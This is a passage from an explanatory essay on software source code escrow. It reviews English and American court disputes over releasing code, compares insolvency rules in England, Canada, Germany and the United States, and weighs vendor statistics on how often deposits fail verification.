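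Piksel also argued, as a fallback, that access meant only viewing the code on Piksel's own servers. FilmFlex's barrister replied that hotel guests with access to the swimming pool are allowed to swim in it. Rose agreed with FilmFlex. The agreement defined source code to include everything necessary to modify the software, so access had to let FilmFlex modify it, which viewing about three million lines of code would not.

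The remaining argument could matter to customers with no escrow. FilmFlex owned the newer part of the software and had a licence to modify the rest. Rose held that these rights implied a right to receive a copy, because FilmFlex could not use them without the source code, which Piksel had. Piksel compared the code to a painting, since an artist may keep the copyright but cannot demand the canvas back from a buyer. Rose found the comparison unhelpful because a vendor that supplies a copy of its code still has its own. She based the implied right on the contract's wide licence, so a customer licensed only to run the object code could not make the same argument.

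Piksel objected that on this reading FilmFlex could have taken the code the day after signing, given it to another developer and never paid Piksel for any work. Rose did not have to decide the point, because FilmFlex had by then paid more than £7 million over the whole project. She said that even a contract that allowed this would have made commercial sense for a vendor that hoped to keep a good relationship.

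Clause 9.10 gave FilmFlex the code if somebody took over Piksel, but nothing reduced FilmFlex's rights when Piksel's competitor Vubiquity bought FilmFlex and the relationship went wrong. Competitive harm had weighed heavily in December but played almost no part in February, because Rose was deciding what the contract meant. Piksel's remaining protection was the licence, which allowed FilmFlex to use Piksel's part of the software for its own business but not to sell it or license it freely to others. The High Court also specified that FilmFlex was to receive a copy that it could keep, alter and pass to a third party without Piksel's involvement.

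### Code due only after payment

Transparently hired Growth Capital Ventures in 2019 to build a platform for settling divorces, for £200,030 in cash and £139,570 in Transparently's own shares. It had paid all the cash by July 2020. The work ran late, and the companies disagreed about whether the remaining tasks were repairs or extras. Growth Capital Ventures stopped work in about April or May 2021. Transparently terminated the contract in October and applied in December for the source code, related documents and control of the hosting accounts.

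In *Transparently Limited v Growth Capital Ventures Limited* (2022), Mrs Justice O'Farrell in the High Court refused to order the developer to hand over the code. The contract required handover after termination "for any reason", but only once Transparently had paid its invoices and issued the shares, and it had not issued the shares. Transparently argued that the software was too poor to justify the full price, and its tests had found that 76 per cent of the features planned for the final version were missing. O'Farrell held that the contract based the price on the cost of the work, not its value, so proving the defects would not have met the condition for receiving the code. She found that the claim did not raise a serious question to be tried.

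O'Farrell considered the rest of the test in case she was wrong. Transparently estimated its lost revenue at £2.78 million and its future lost profits at more than £19 million, which suggested that a court could calculate its loss. Transparently also said it had almost run out of cash and could not raise more without the code. She found the evidence for this incomplete. In any case, a company with no money could not back its cross-undertaking, so the evidence Transparently offered to show urgency weakened its application. She also pointed out that Transparently could issue the shares, take the code and challenge the share issue later.

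Transparently cited two cases in which customers obtained software before trial. In the *Nottingham* case, the vendor was insolvent and could not have paid damages, and the termination clause did not make delivery depend on payment. In *Psychometric Services v Merant*, reported in 2002, the contract strongly supported the customer's right to the source code and to move to another supplier. A customer can therefore win before trial if its contract is plain enough. FilmFlex might have used that argument in December 2014, since its contract turned out to be strong. But Barling did not assess the strength of FilmFlex's case because of the agreement to treat it as merely arguable.

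### A publisher's step-in right

A customer may also have some influence over whether a release condition occurs. Victura had spent more than $50 million on a video game, *Six Days in Fallujah*, before it signed a publishing agreement in October 2025, according to Lewis Silkin's *Game developer and publisher battle over step in rights* (2026). The publisher agreed to provide about $3 million for marketing and up to $8 million for development, with the development money paid in stages as it approved each new version. If a version and two resubmissions failed, the publisher could "step in", taking over development and receiving the source code. Its share of net revenue would then rise from 50 to 75 per cent.

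The publisher rejected version 0.6 because characters froze mid-action and the game loaded slowly. It then rejected two resubmissions and claimed that its step-in right took effect on 1 May 2026. Victura claimed to have ended the agreement two days earlier because of the publisher's breach. Solicitors Journal's *High Court refuses to hand either side the 'keys to the kingdom'* (2026) reports that Victura also alleged the publisher had decided in advance to fail the version to get the code. English law often implies a duty to exercise contractual discretion honestly and rationally, which the publisher may have broken if the allegation is true.

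Each side asked for control of the game until trial. On 17 August 2026 Mr Justice Richards refused both applications. He found that money would not adequately compensate either company, so he weighed the risks. Victura had the skill to finish the game but no secure funding, and could not properly back its cross-undertaking. The publisher had enough money and expertise, but it had invested only $2.6 million, and if Victura's allegation was right, an order for the code would have given the publisher what it had schemed to get. A new team would also have needed time to learn the code, so an early handover might not have sped up development.

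Richards ordered the publisher to restore Victura's access to the PlayStation and Xbox developer portals. He suggested that Victura let the publisher evaluate version 0.8, which Victura had withheld, and that the two sides negotiate. The allegation about the rejected version remains unproven, and Richards did not have to decide whether the step-in was valid.

The law firm Bristows' commentary *A step-in to the unknown* suggests that escrow can remove one of the main practical barriers to using a step-in right. Escrow would have given the publisher a copy that did not depend on Victura's cooperation. But Victura could still have sent contrary instructions, and the companies would have had the same dispute over whether the version was good enough. Bristows notes that the agreement let the publisher judge whether a version was "satisfactory", and recommends clear, objective criteria.

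FilmFlex also triggered its own right to the code, by appointing Aditi, but its contract expressly gave it that choice, so its motive did not matter. Victura's publisher was entitled to the code only if the game actually fell short, and the publisher itself judged whether it did. Such a condition invites a dispute about good faith, which a judge can rarely resolve before witnesses testify.

### A vendor that withdraws support

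The closest English ruling on abandoned support is *BLL v STI*, which Mr Justice Constable decided in the High Court on 3 July 2026. BLL sells digital gift cards through an online platform linked to a travel booking system. In 2016 it hired a British company, DT, to build the platform for £78,000, and from 2017 it paid a monthly fee to keep the platform running. DT's business passed to a second company in 2017. STI, a Canadian company, bought that company in 2023.

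In February 2026 a security breach took the platform offline until 6 March. On 26 March BLL asked STI to deposit with an escrow agent everything needed to rebuild and run the platform. Four days later STI gave three months' notice that it would close DT's old system, which BLL and 14 other customers still used. It later offered to keep BLL's platform online until the end of August, but without support after June. BLL applied for wide-ranging orders that would have made STI keep the platform running, maintain it, preserve its records and explain how it worked.

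The 2016 contract had an escrow clause that obliged the supplier, "On Completion", to make whatever arrangements BLL reasonably required for depositing source code at BLL's expense. DT completed the platform in 2017, but BLL made no request under the clause for nearly ten years. When STI withdrew, there was no deposit to release, so BLL had to show that STI still owed it one.

BLL first had to show that the 2016 contract bound STI, which had never signed it. English courts can infer from conduct that a new company has taken over a contract (novation), but only if the inference is necessary to make business sense of what the parties did. STI said it had only a simple contract to host and support the platform. Constable thought perhaps only some of the old duties had passed to STI. He saw a reasonable argument that the escrow duty, which had arisen on completion and which BLL had never invoked,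 was not among them.

BLL also needed to show that the withdrawal was a breach. It first claimed that STI could not end the contract by giving notice. At the hearing, its barrister conceded that STI could, but argued for 12 months' notice instead of three. She based the 12 months on the time it had taken to build the platform, and BLL offered no expert evidence of how long a move would take. STI gave evidence that the other 14 customers had already moved or would have done so within the three months. BLL replied that its platform was more complex, but Constable was far from having a high degree of assurance that BLL was right.

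The parties' arbitration clause was another obstacle. Under the Arbitration Act 1996, the court could act without the arbitrator's permission or the other side's agreement only if the case was urgent. BLL had known the closing date since March but had still not begun an arbitration when the court heard its application on 18 June, so Constable held that any urgency was largely BLL's own doing. Escrow customers face a similar problem if the licence provides for disputes to go to court and the escrow agreement provides for arbitration, because the parties may argue about who should decide before anyone decides whether a release condition has occurred.

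Constable also did not accept that the loss of the platform would be impossible to compensate. BLL's founder predicted the swift collapse of a business with annual revenue of about £3.9 million. The judge compared BLL to a company whose shop or factory has burned down, a kind of loss that courts regularly calculate. He thought the permanent loss of data might be impossible to compensate, and said that the order he would most readily have made was one to preserve materials. That order was unnecessary because STI had offered to preserve or hand over everything it held that was specific to BLL's site, including the source code. He asked for the order dismissing the application to record that offer.

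The material STI could hand over might not have been much use. In May its vice-president of technology told BLL's experts, who came from NCC, that no remaining employee knew enough to demonstrate a full build. The platform also could not run without services it shared with other customers. BLL had asked for a complete written explanation of the architecture, but Constable said that a court would order a vendor to create new documents only in the clearest and strongest cases. A customer therefore cannot count on a court order to fill the gaps in a deposit after the programmers have left.

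An escrow set up in 2017 would have let NCC watch a build while DT's developers were still there. BLL would still have needed a release condition that covered what happened, and the most common ones might not have. STI was solvent, and if it was entitled to end the service on three months' notice, doing so was not a breach. The SCL article attributes some escrow failures to the habit of treating the standard terms as fixed, with release only for insolvency or an uncorrected failure to maintain. Under the article's own wording, which covers a supplier that stops support "for any reason", BLL would not have had to argue about notice.

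### American disputes and the missing rulings

Published American decisions are less helpful. In 2012 Smartmatic, a maker of voting systems, sued Dominion Voting Systems in the Delaware Court of Chancery for allegedly withholding technology and services that Dominion had licensed to it. A subsidiary of Iron Mountain, the escrow agent, was also a defendant but filed no brief on the motion decided in May 2013. The court denied both sides' requests for partial judgment without a trial because the contract's phrase "in the United States" might or might not include Puerto Rico, according to the law firm Potter Anderson's summary, *Smartmatic Int’l Corp. v. Dominion Voting Sys. Int’l Corp*. The ruling gives no guidance on what a customer must prove to obtain withheld source code.

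A Texas dispute suggests that a temporary access code can keep a customer's software running during a lawsuit. *ExxonMobil Global Services Company et al v. Gensym Corporation et al* (US District Court for the Western District of Texas, 2013) concerned a software licence, maintenance and the codes that ExxonMobil needed to use the program. To avoid an injunction, Gensym gave ExxonMobil an access code for three months. A temporary code discloses none of the vendor's secrets, so a vendor can agree to it without the risk that worried Barling, but it does not help a customer whose program needs repair.

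Neither American ruling decided whether a vendor had abandoned its software, and the English judges did not have to decide that. FilmFlex relied on an event that nobody disputed. The other English rulings settled only who would hold the code until a trial or an arbitration, and a party that loses at that stage may still win later. No customer in these cases obtained the deposit from an agent by proving that slow repairs or unanswered calls amounted to a material breach. The cases therefore show how a judge will read a customer's contracts and weigh an urgent request, but not how much neglect amounts to a material breach.

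The disputes that reach judgment are also a skewed sample. Lewis Silkin notes that game developers and publishers usually settle arguments over a rejected version before anyone sues. A party with a hopeless case has good reason to give way, the vendor by releasing the code or resuming support and the customer by buying another product. Bristows adds that the threat of a step-in can push a supplier to repair the relationship, because handing over the code is so unattractive. In those cases, the customer gets its software repaired and no court has to decide whether the release condition was met.

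## Insolvency rules in other countries

A vendor outside the United States will usually go through insolvency under its home country's law, so identically worded release conditions may hold or fail depending on where the vendor is based. England, Canada and Germany each treat clauses triggered by insolvency differently, and the collapse of a German chipmaker led to a dispute over whether German or American rules applied to its US patent licences.

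### England and the anti-deprivation rule

American law bans ipso facto clauses by statute, but England has no similar ban that covers a failing vendor's release conditions. English judges instead apply the anti-deprivation rule, which dates from the eighteenth century. It prevents a company from validly agreeing that its property will pass to someone else when it becomes bankrupt, if this would deprive its creditors of the value.

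In an 1873 case, an inventor named Jeavons had sold two companies his patent for improving armour plate in return for royalties, and had borrowed £12,500 from them. The companies could keep half of the royalties towards the loan in any event, and the other half if Jeavons went bankrupt. The court enforced the first term but not the second, because the second gave the lenders something extra only on bankruptcy.

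In 1880 the Court of Appeal considered an agreement that gave a landowner a builder's materials if the builder broke the contract or went bankrupt. The builder went bankrupt without breaking the contract, so the landowner lost. Two of the judges said a forfeiture for breach would have been valid. By the same reasoning, a customer could lose its right to claim an escrow deposit when the vendor becomes insolvent but keep its right to claim the deposit when the vendor breaches the contract.

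The modern test comes from the UK Supreme Court's decision in *Belmont Park Investments PTY Limited v BNY Corporate Trustee Services Limited* (2011), which arose from the collapse of the investment bank Lehman Brothers. Companies that Lehman set up had sold notes to investors and used the money to buy safe bonds as collateral. A Lehman subsidiary had a swap contract with each company and normally had first claim on the collateral, but the investors' claim came first if the subsidiary defaulted, for example by filing for bankruptcy. The subsidiary filed in October 2008 and argued that the switch in priority had unlawfully taken its property.

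Lord Collins, who gave the leading judgment, disagreed. He held that the rule does not apply to a commercial deal made in good faith unless its predominant purpose, or one of its main purposes, was to deprive a party of property on bankruptcy. Many defaults unconnected with insolvency could also have switched the priority, which suggested to him that nobody had designed the term to evade insolvency law. The investors had also, in substance, provided the collateral. But he rejected the idea that a term escapes the rule just because it was in the contract from the start, since the rule would then cover almost nothing.

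No English court appears to have applied this test to source code. An escrow customer would have a good case, because its purpose in using escrow is to keep its software running and the usual release conditions include breach and abandoned support as well as insolvency. The vendor also keeps its copyright and its own copy of the code, so its creditors lose only the value of secrecy.

A liquidator could answer that the vendor wrote the code at its own expense, whereas Lehman's investors had paid for the collateral. Lord Collins said that the source of an asset may be important and sometimes decisive. A customer that paid for custom software, as FilmFlex did, should therefore have a stronger case than one that licensed a standard product. An escrow with insolvency as its only release condition would be the hardest to defend.

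Baker McKenzie describes a more ambitious arrangement, in which the vendor assigns the intellectual property itself to an escrow agent, who holds it on trust and transfers it to the customer if the vendor becomes insolvent. This is riskier under the anti-deprivation rule, because the creditors lose the whole asset. The trust might not help, since a trustee also held the security in the Lehman case, and Lord Collins still looked at the substance of the arrangement.

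### Breach after an English insolvency has begun

A release for breach is safe from the anti-deprivation rule if the customer completes it before the vendor's insolvency. It is less certain to be safe if the vendor stops maintaining the software a month after liquidation begins. In *Ex parte Newitt*, decided soon after the 1880 case, the court allowed a landowner to take a bankrupt builder's goods for breach, even though the seizure came after the bankruptcy. The Court of Appeal said in the Lehman litigation that *Newitt* could no longer stand and that nothing justifies such a deprivation once bankruptcy begins, but Lord Collins left the question open.

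The judges also considered whether the rule applies when another company's insolvency is the trigger. Lehman's parent company had filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008, 18 days before the subsidiary. The Supreme Court did not need to decide the point, but Lord Collins agreed with the lower courts that a switch caused by the parent's earlier filing would fall outside the rule. A customer could therefore add the insolvency of the vendor's parent to its release conditions, but this would help only if the parent failed first and the vendor could not show that the clause was a device to evade the rule.

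A valid release may be delayed if the vendor goes into administration, a procedure often used to try to rescue a company. During administration, a statutory moratorium prevents others from taking steps against the company's property. According to Mondaq's *How to deal with an insolvent IT supplier*, a court might treat the customer's claim on the escrow agent as a claim on the vendor's property. If so, the moratorium could freeze the release until the administration ends. The automatic stay creates a similar problem in the United States.

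The customer also needs to keep its licence, and England has no equivalent of section 365(n). Knapper, Thorn and colleagues (2026) explain that a liquidator has a statutory power to disclaim burdensome contracts, while an administrator does not. But an administrator can cause the vendor to breach the licence, which leaves the customer with an unsecured claim for damages. Courts rarely order an insolvent licensor to perform.

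A promise in the licence alone is weaker than a deposit with a third party. Alston Asquith's *Source code licences and deposit accounts* warns that a clause entitling the customer to the source code on the supplier's insolvency would not be effective by itself, because a company in liquidation would no longer have the right to supply the code.

### Canada rejects the English test

In *Chandos Construction v Deloitte Restructuring* (October 2020), the Supreme Court of Canada declined to follow *Belmont Park* on the anti-deprivation rule. It held that judges must look at the effect of a clause, whatever its purpose. The court based this on Canada's bankruptcy statute, under which a bankrupt's property passes immediately to the trustee.

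An escrow agreement made in good faith could therefore be enforceable in England but not in Canada. The customer's best argument in Canada would be that releasing a copy takes nothing from the estate. The trustee would reply, as in the United States, that a release lowers the program's sale price.

Release conditions that do not mention insolvency may also be unenforceable under Canadian law. In 2013 the Ontario Court of Appeal considered a contract that one party had ended for non-payment. Where insolvency indirectly caused the missed payment, Canadian courts may treat the termination clause as if insolvency itself had triggered it. A trustee could make the same argument about a vendor that missed a repair because it could not pay its programmers.

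### Germany and conditional transfers

Under section 103 of the German Insolvency Code, an insolvency administrator can choose whether to perform a contract that neither side has fully performed. In 2008 the German parliament's legal committee considered a new section, 108a, that would have protected licensees when a licensor became insolvent. A lawyer told the committee in a written opinion that section 103 applied to licences, on the clearly prevailing view, and that an administrator could use it to take a licence away (Leithaus 2008, *Stellungnahme zur Vorbereitung der öffentlichen Anhörung vor dem Rechtsausschuss des Deutschen Bundestages*).

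One witness at the Bundestag hearing supported the change (*Wortprotokoll*, the verbatim record). The witness said that it would not favour licensees unfairly, because they would keep paying fees into the estate, and that licences already essentially survived insolvency in the United States and Japan. The proposal failed, as did a second draft in 2012.

German lawyers have therefore used workarounds, such as pledging the intellectual property to the licensee or placing it in a trust. The 2008 witness called the pledge unworkable in practice. INDat Report (2012) records a similar criticism from the law professor McGuire, who thought the workarounds did not suit the parties' economic interests.

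Another workaround is a conditional transfer, in which the vendor transfers a right in advance but the transfer takes effect only if a stated event occurs. In case IX ZR 162/04, decided in November 2005 by the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, a conditional transfer of software rights survived the insolvency. *Open Source in der Insolvenz*, a German article about open-source licences, cites the ruling to support the view that a licensee can keep its rights despite the administrator's decision about the contract.

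The result is consistent with section 161 of the German Civil Code. Suppose that in March 2027 a vendor transfers to its customer the right to modify a program, on condition that maintenance has stopped for 60 days. The vendor becomes insolvent in June, maintenance stops on 1 July, and the condition is met at the end of August. If the administrator sells the same right to someone else before then, section 161 makes the sale ineffective to the extent that it would defeat the customer's transfer. The transfer needs no further act by the vendor, so the customer acquires the right even if the administrator refuses to perform the rest of the contract.

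The result would be different if the vendor had only promised to transfer the right later. That promise would be an unperformed duty, which the administrator could refuse to carry out. Much the same difference exists in the US between a licence granted in advance and a promise to grant one on release.

In Germany, it is doubtful whether the vendor's insolvency can itself be a release condition. Under section 119 of the Insolvency Code, an agreement has no effect if it excludes or limits in advance the administrator's choice whether to perform the contract, and an administrator could argue that a transfer triggered by an insolvency filing does that. A condition based on lost maintenance is less open to this objection. The customer also has to show that the vendor transferred something before the insolvency, and a standard escrow agreement may transfer nothing until the agent releases the deposit.

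### Control of the deposit

Štorha's *Software source code escrow agreement and legal obstacles of its execution* (2020), a master's thesis at the University of Latvia that compares US and German law, mainly concerns the vendor's continuing control over the deposit. Štorha argues that the depositor in a classical escrow gives up control of what it hands over, whereas standard software escrow terms let the vendor refuse to consent to a release. The vendor has the strongest reason to refuse when it is bankrupt.

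Štorha adds that the licence and the escrow agreement may assign the resulting dispute to different forums, and that US bankruptcy law creates further obstacles for the customer. The thesis concludes that escrow does not seem a viable way to protect a customer from the vendor's bankruptcy.

Štorha is right about the vendor's control, but the conclusion is too broad. It relies mainly on obstacles in US law, and the ban on ipso facto clauses does not cover a failure to repair. Štorha also infers that escrow "rarely" serves its purpose from contract terms and legal rules, not from a count of successful and failed releases. Contracts can reduce the vendor's control through release on demand or, in Germany, through a conditional transfer, though a vendor with valuable secrets may well refuse both.

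### A German insolvency in an American court

Qimonda, a German maker of memory chips, filed for insolvency in Munich in January 2009. Its main assets were about 10,000 patents, some 4,000 of them American. It had exchanged patent licences with most of its large competitors, because a new chip may use so many patented ideas that no manufacturer can check them all. The court-appointed administrator, Michael Jaffé, wrote to the licensees that their licences were "no longer enforceable" under section 103. He wanted to sell new licences for cash, and an economist who testified for him estimated that these could bring in about $47 million a year.

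Jaffé also needed authority over the American patents, so he asked a bankruptcy court in Virginia to recognise the German case under chapter 15. The court gave him control of Qimonda's US assets, but its order also applied section 365. Samsung and another licensee, Elpida, relied on section 365(n) to keep their licences. The bankruptcy court then reversed itself, called the reference to section 365 "improvident" and held that German law governed the licences.

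The licensees appealed, and the district court sent the case back. Under chapter 15, a judge may give a foreign administrator this kind of control only if the interests of creditors and others, including the bankrupt company, are "sufficiently protected". After a four-day hearing in March 2011, the bankruptcy court decided that section 365(n) should protect the licensees, though it considered the balance close. They had invested heavily in American research and factories on the assumption that Qimonda would not sue them. Jaffé had offered to license the patents again at a reasonable royalty, but companies that had already built their factories could no longer avoid paying by designing around a patent. A buyer of the patents might also become insolvent in Germany and cancel the new licences.

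The Fourth Circuit's *Michael Jaffe v. Samsung Electronics Company* (2013) upheld that decision. In 1985, before Congress passed section 365(n), the same court had let a bankrupt licensor end Lubrizol's licence. The US government had asked the judges to reverse, arguing that section 365(n) could not restrict Jaffé, a German administrator in a German proceeding. The judges answered that the lower court had only attached a condition to the power it gave him over American patents. He could still deal with the other patents as German law allowed.

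The Fourth Circuit upheld the bankruptcy court's decision in *Jaffe v. Samsung* because that court had reasonably balanced the interests of the two sides, so a different balance could produce a different result. ArentFox Schiff's *US Supreme Court Declines Review Fourth Circuit Decision Jaffe v Samsung* describes the ruling as based on US public policy, which was the bankruptcy court's second reason.

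Jaffé v. Samsung involved no source code or escrow agent, and the balance of interests might be less favourable to an escrow customer. Section 365(n) required Jaffé only to refrain from suing licensees, whereas releasing source code discloses a secret. A customer that could replace its software within months would also have much less at stake than a company with a chip factory. An American judge can intervene under chapter 15 only if the foreign administrator asks for help in the United States. If the vendor, the agent and the deposit are all in Germany, the administrator may never need to ask. On the Fourth Circuit's reasoning, an international customer could keep its licence in the United States but lose it in Germany.

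### Comparison by country

The table compares release when the vendor files for insolvency with release when the vendor stops performing. The last column lists questions that no court appears to have decided.

| Country and condition | Valid? | Authority | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, filing | Probably not, once the vendor has filed | Section 365(e)(1) | Whether the ban on ipso facto clauses covers an escrow release |
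| United States, non-performance | Yes, if the contract provides for it and the court lifts the stay | Section 365(n); the Bluberi case, on the need for a contractual right | Whether section 365(n) makes it unnecessary to lift the stay |
| England, filing | Probably, if the arrangement is commercial and made in good faith | *Belmont Park*, by analogy | Whether releasing a copy deprives the vendor of property |
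| England, non-performance | Yes, before insolvency begins | *Belmont Park* and the 1880 builder's case | Whether a breach after that date is enough |
| Canada, filing | Probably not, if the release reduces the value of the estate | *Chandos*, by analogy | Whether releasing a copy does so |
| Canada, non-performance | Uncertain if lack of money caused the failure | The 2013 Ontario decision, by analogy | Whether that decision extends to missed repairs |
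| Germany, filing | Doubtful | Section 119 of the Insolvency Code | Whether such a release limits the administrator's choice |
| Germany, non-performance | Probably, if the vendor has already made a conditional transfer | Section 161 of the Civil Code; the 2005 ruling | Whether a standard escrow agreement counts as such a transfer |

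## What the records of deposits and releases show

A release condition can be valid in every country and still give the customer nothing if the agent never releases the deposit or the deposit is unusable. Escrow companies know how often this happens but publish little about it. Most of the public figures come from Iron Mountain, which sold escrow and deposit testing until NCC Group bought that business. Worse figures gave customers more reason to pay for its tests.

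### How many deposits and releases

Escode's *Source Code Escrow*, an undated sales page, claims more than 14,000 customers in 135 countries. The number of deposits could be much higher or lower, since one customer may have many deposits and many customers may share one. IDG Research (2008), a market research firm, polled readers of the magazine *CIO* and, separately, Iron Mountain's own customers. According to Iron Mountain's *Results of CIO Survey Demonstrate Importance of Technology Escrow Verification* (2009), 62 per cent of 174 respondents always or sometimes included escrow in their software agreements. That figure may include respondents who had used escrow only once, and people who care about escrow are more likely to answer a survey about it.

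No escrow agent appears to publish the number of deposits it has released. The closest figure comes from Frank Bruno of Iron Mountain, who said in a March 2006 webcast for the Association of Corporate Counsel that release requests had risen 61 per cent from the previous decade to the current one, with figures only up to 2005. If he was comparing ten years with six, customers were making about 2.7 times as many requests a year. But he gave no starting number, so the rise could have been from 100 requests to 161 or from 1,000 to 1,610. He was also counting requests, not releases, and vendors will have blocked some of them.

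In Bruno's ranking of the reasons for requests, loss of support came first, the end of the vendor's business second at 22 per cent, and bankruptcy third, so bankruptcy accounted for at most 22 per cent of requests. Bruno explained that filing for bankruptcy costs money, so some small developers close without filing. If his ranking is typical, the doubts about bankruptcy clauses in US law affect only a minority of requests. The ranking may understate bankruptcies, though, because a customer whose bankrupt vendor has also stopped answering calls can cite the lost support instead.

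Mezrich (2001), in *Source Code Escrow*, argued that customers might not need escrow at all, partly because releases were so infrequent. A listener raised the same doubt in a second webcast, co-sponsored by Iron Mountain. John Boruvka, a vice-president at the company, answered that the best escrow is one the customer never needs, or one it threatens to use until the vendor fixes the problem (transcript, Association of Corporate Counsel, *Attorney Best Practices for Minimizing Risk for Technology Licensees & Licensors*, 2008). He was selling the service, but Bristows made a similar point about step-in rights. Release figures don't count the cases where a vendor repairs its software to avoid a release, so a low count would not prove that escrow is useless.

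### How many deposits fail a test

In the 2006 webcast Bruno said that 66 per cent of the deposits sent in for analysis were incomplete, and that in 92 per cent of cases Iron Mountain could not compile the code without more help from the developers. He added that 38 per cent of tested deposits had no build instructions, which tell a programmer how to turn source code into a working program, and that 28 per cent had corrupt media or missing files. He said the figures were Iron Mountain's own, not the industry's, and blamed human error more than bad faith.

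The company's later figures are inconsistent. In May 2008 Boruvka said that 97.4 per cent of analysed deposits lacked the necessary build information. The April 2009 press release presented the 66 and 92 per cent figures as results of a company study, without a sample size, although Bruno had given the same two numbers three years earlier. Iron Mountain's undated *Escrow verification services FAQ* gives "over 76%" instead of 66 but keeps the 92 and 38. In a supplier directory for human resources managers, Iron Mountain put the share of incomplete deposits at 80 to 90 per cent, citing unnamed studies.

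Different definitions may explain some of this. A deposit whose instructions skip a step would not count towards Bruno's 38 per cent, because it does contain build instructions, but it might count towards Boruvka's 97.4 per cent. "Incomplete" is even vaguer. It could mean that half the program is missing, or that nobody recorded the compiler version, which an engineer might work out in an afternoon.

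The figures also cover only tested deposits. In Iron Mountain's *IDG research*, an undated interview, Boruvka said the company verified about half of its deposits. Customers probably pay to test the software they depend on most, or software from the vendors they trust least, so the untested half could be better or worse than the tested half.

The figures also describe deposits as they arrived, before vendors supplied what was missing. As a rough estimate, if vendors repaired every tested deposit and the untested half failed at Bruno's rate of 66 per cent, about a third of all deposits would be incomplete at release. The true share is probably higher, because cheap tests miss faults and vendors keep changing their software after a test.

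No regulator or auditor appears to have published failure rates for source code deposits. ICANN, the body that coordinates internet domain names, runs the closest independent system. Registrars, the companies that sell the names, deposit their registration data with escrow agents. ICANN's *Registrar Data Escrow Deposit Verification and Error Reporting* (2022) matches the requirements for those deposits to a standard set of result codes. If every agent uses these codes, ICANN can compare failures across the industry. Registration data is much easier to check than source code, because nobody has to build a program from it.

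Financial regulators may eventually produce better evidence of how often escrow deposits work. According to an article in ITWeb, a South African technology news site, the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act requires financial firms to consider documented and tested plans for leaving suppliers that support their important services. It also says that regulators sometimes ask to see the escrow agreement. The rules do not make escrow compulsory, but the tests could provide this evidence if regulators published the results.

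### What a test can prove

Escrow agents sell tests in levels, under various names. The table arranges the tests by what they prove, using the levels offered by Iron Mountain, Codekeeper and Utah-based EscrowTech (*Technical Verification Software & Deposit Verification*).

| Test | What a pass proves | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| List the files and scan them for viruses | The agent can read the deposit | Files may be missing or out of date |
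| An engineer reviews the code, documentation and outside components | Nothing obvious is missing | The build instructions may not work |
| Compile the code | The deposit can produce a program | It may not be the program the customer runs |
| Compare the result with the customer's installed copy | The deposit matches the version in use that day | The program may need a server or database that is not in the deposit |
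| Install the program and run it | The software works | The customer's staff may be unable to repair it |
| Recover the software and data without the vendor, then test chosen business functions | The customer could keep those functions going | Later updates may not work |

A deposit can pass one level of verification and fail the next. ASIS International's *With IT You Get Escrow* (2005), an article by the head of Iron Mountain's escrow business, describes a retailer whose deposit included licence keys for adding cash registers to its stores. A file listing would have shown the keys, but they could not activate any more registers. Another deposit had no build instructions, and having them written cost $80,000. The fare-collection software of New Jersey's public transport authority passed a thorough test.

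If the developer helps with a compile test, the deposit can look more complete than it is. When the agent has to phone the developer five times before the code compiles, the deposit may not be enough for someone without that help. The agent should add the developer's answers to the deposit and then build the program again without help. This is easy while the developer is in business, but after a collapse the customer may have nobody to phone.

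A passed test also applies only to the version the agent tested. ITWeb gives the example of a five-year-old escrow whose vendor has since changed libraries, added components and moved to the cloud. The SCL article advises customers to have the vendor deposit both the current version and the previous one, in case the latest contains errors. It also recommends replacing the stored copy periodically because the storage media can deteriorate.

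### What customers did with the code

Trans World Entertainment, an American chain of music and video shops, had more than 12,000 machines that let shoppers scan a CD or DVD and sample it. It put the machines' software in escrow and paid for a test of whether the code could be recompiled and run. The developer later went out of business, and ASIS International reports that Trans World had everything it needed to rebuild and maintain the program.

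Boruvka gave two more examples in the interview. A publishing company obtained the code of a start-up that had run out of money, and hired the start-up's engineers to continue the work. A healthcare organisation obtained the code of an information system after another company bought the developer and stopped supporting the product. Escode's *Release Event Case Study* (2025) describes a financial institution that kept its staff services running after its human resources software vendor went into administration.

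Sellers of escrow chose all of these examples, and their marketing is unlikely to include a customer that received a useless disc. The closest thing to a customer's own account comes from Jason Anderman, an in-house lawyer at the medical technology company Becton Dickinson, who spoke in the 2008 webcast. He said he had once obtained a release by reading the conditions and presenting the evidence, and that it was "a life-saver". He didn't explain what the programmers then did with the code. He also said that for much of the software his company licensed, none of the more than 900 people in its IT department could do anything with the source code even if they had it.

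### What a customer needs after a release

A customer has to read the files, recreate the developer's working environment, compile the code and install the result before it can repair anything. EscrowTech's *The Purpose of Software Escrow (And How to Do It Right)* (2004) recommends depositing configuration details as well as the usual documentation and build tools. The vendor need not deposit a compiler that anyone can buy, but it should name the exact version. Even then, the compiler may no longer be sold when the deposit is released.

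Components from other companies are harder to put in escrow. EscrowTech gives the example of a word processor with another company's spell checker. The vendor may not have the spell checker's source code, or may have it without permission to deposit it. The customer can ask the vendor to negotiate that permission in advance. If the vendor can't get it, the customer may still be able to replace the spell checker or buy support from its maker, which may still be in business after the vendor fails.

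The customer also needs people to work on the code. It can hire contractors, share them with other stranded customers, or look for the vendor's former engineers, as the publishing company did. Bruno said that many deposits lacked the names and home addresses of the key technical staff, who would probably be looking for work if the vendor had closed. The licence must allow contractors to see the code. Anderman said he fought for that clause in every agreement and rarely failed to get it, except from vendors that dominated their markets.

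The customer should settle all this before it asks for the code because, according to Escode's *Please Release My Software Escrow*, the escrow agreement ends once the agent has processed a release. A customer that then finds a password missing can no longer rely on the agreement to get it.

### Multiplying the chances

Suppose 100 customers lose support for software they have in escrow. For each customer to succeed, four steps must go right. The chance of that is the product of the chances of each step, given that the earlier ones succeeded. All the percentages below are invented, because nobody has published reliable ones.

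| Step | Invented chance | Overall chance if this step were certain |
|---|---|---|
| The loss of support meets a release condition | 80% | 16.8% |
| The vendor does not block the release until it is too late | 70% | 19.2% |
| The deposit is complete | 40% | 33.6% |
| The customer can use it | 60% | 22.4% |

The overall chance is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.6, or 13.4 per cent, so about 13 of the 100 customers end up with software they can maintain. The deposit matters most here because it is the weakest step. If thorough testing raised its chance from 40 to 90 per cent, the overall chance would rise to 30 per cent. If good contractors then raised the last step from 60 to 85 per cent, the overall chance would reach 43 per cent. Better testing and staff could not raise it above 56 per cent, because the first two steps depend on the contract and the vendor.

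Iron Mountain's figures are a poor replacement for the invented 40 per cent. The overall chance is 11 per cent if 66 per cent of deposits are unusable, and below 1 per cent if 97.4 per cent are. Both are probably too low, since an incomplete deposit may still be useful.

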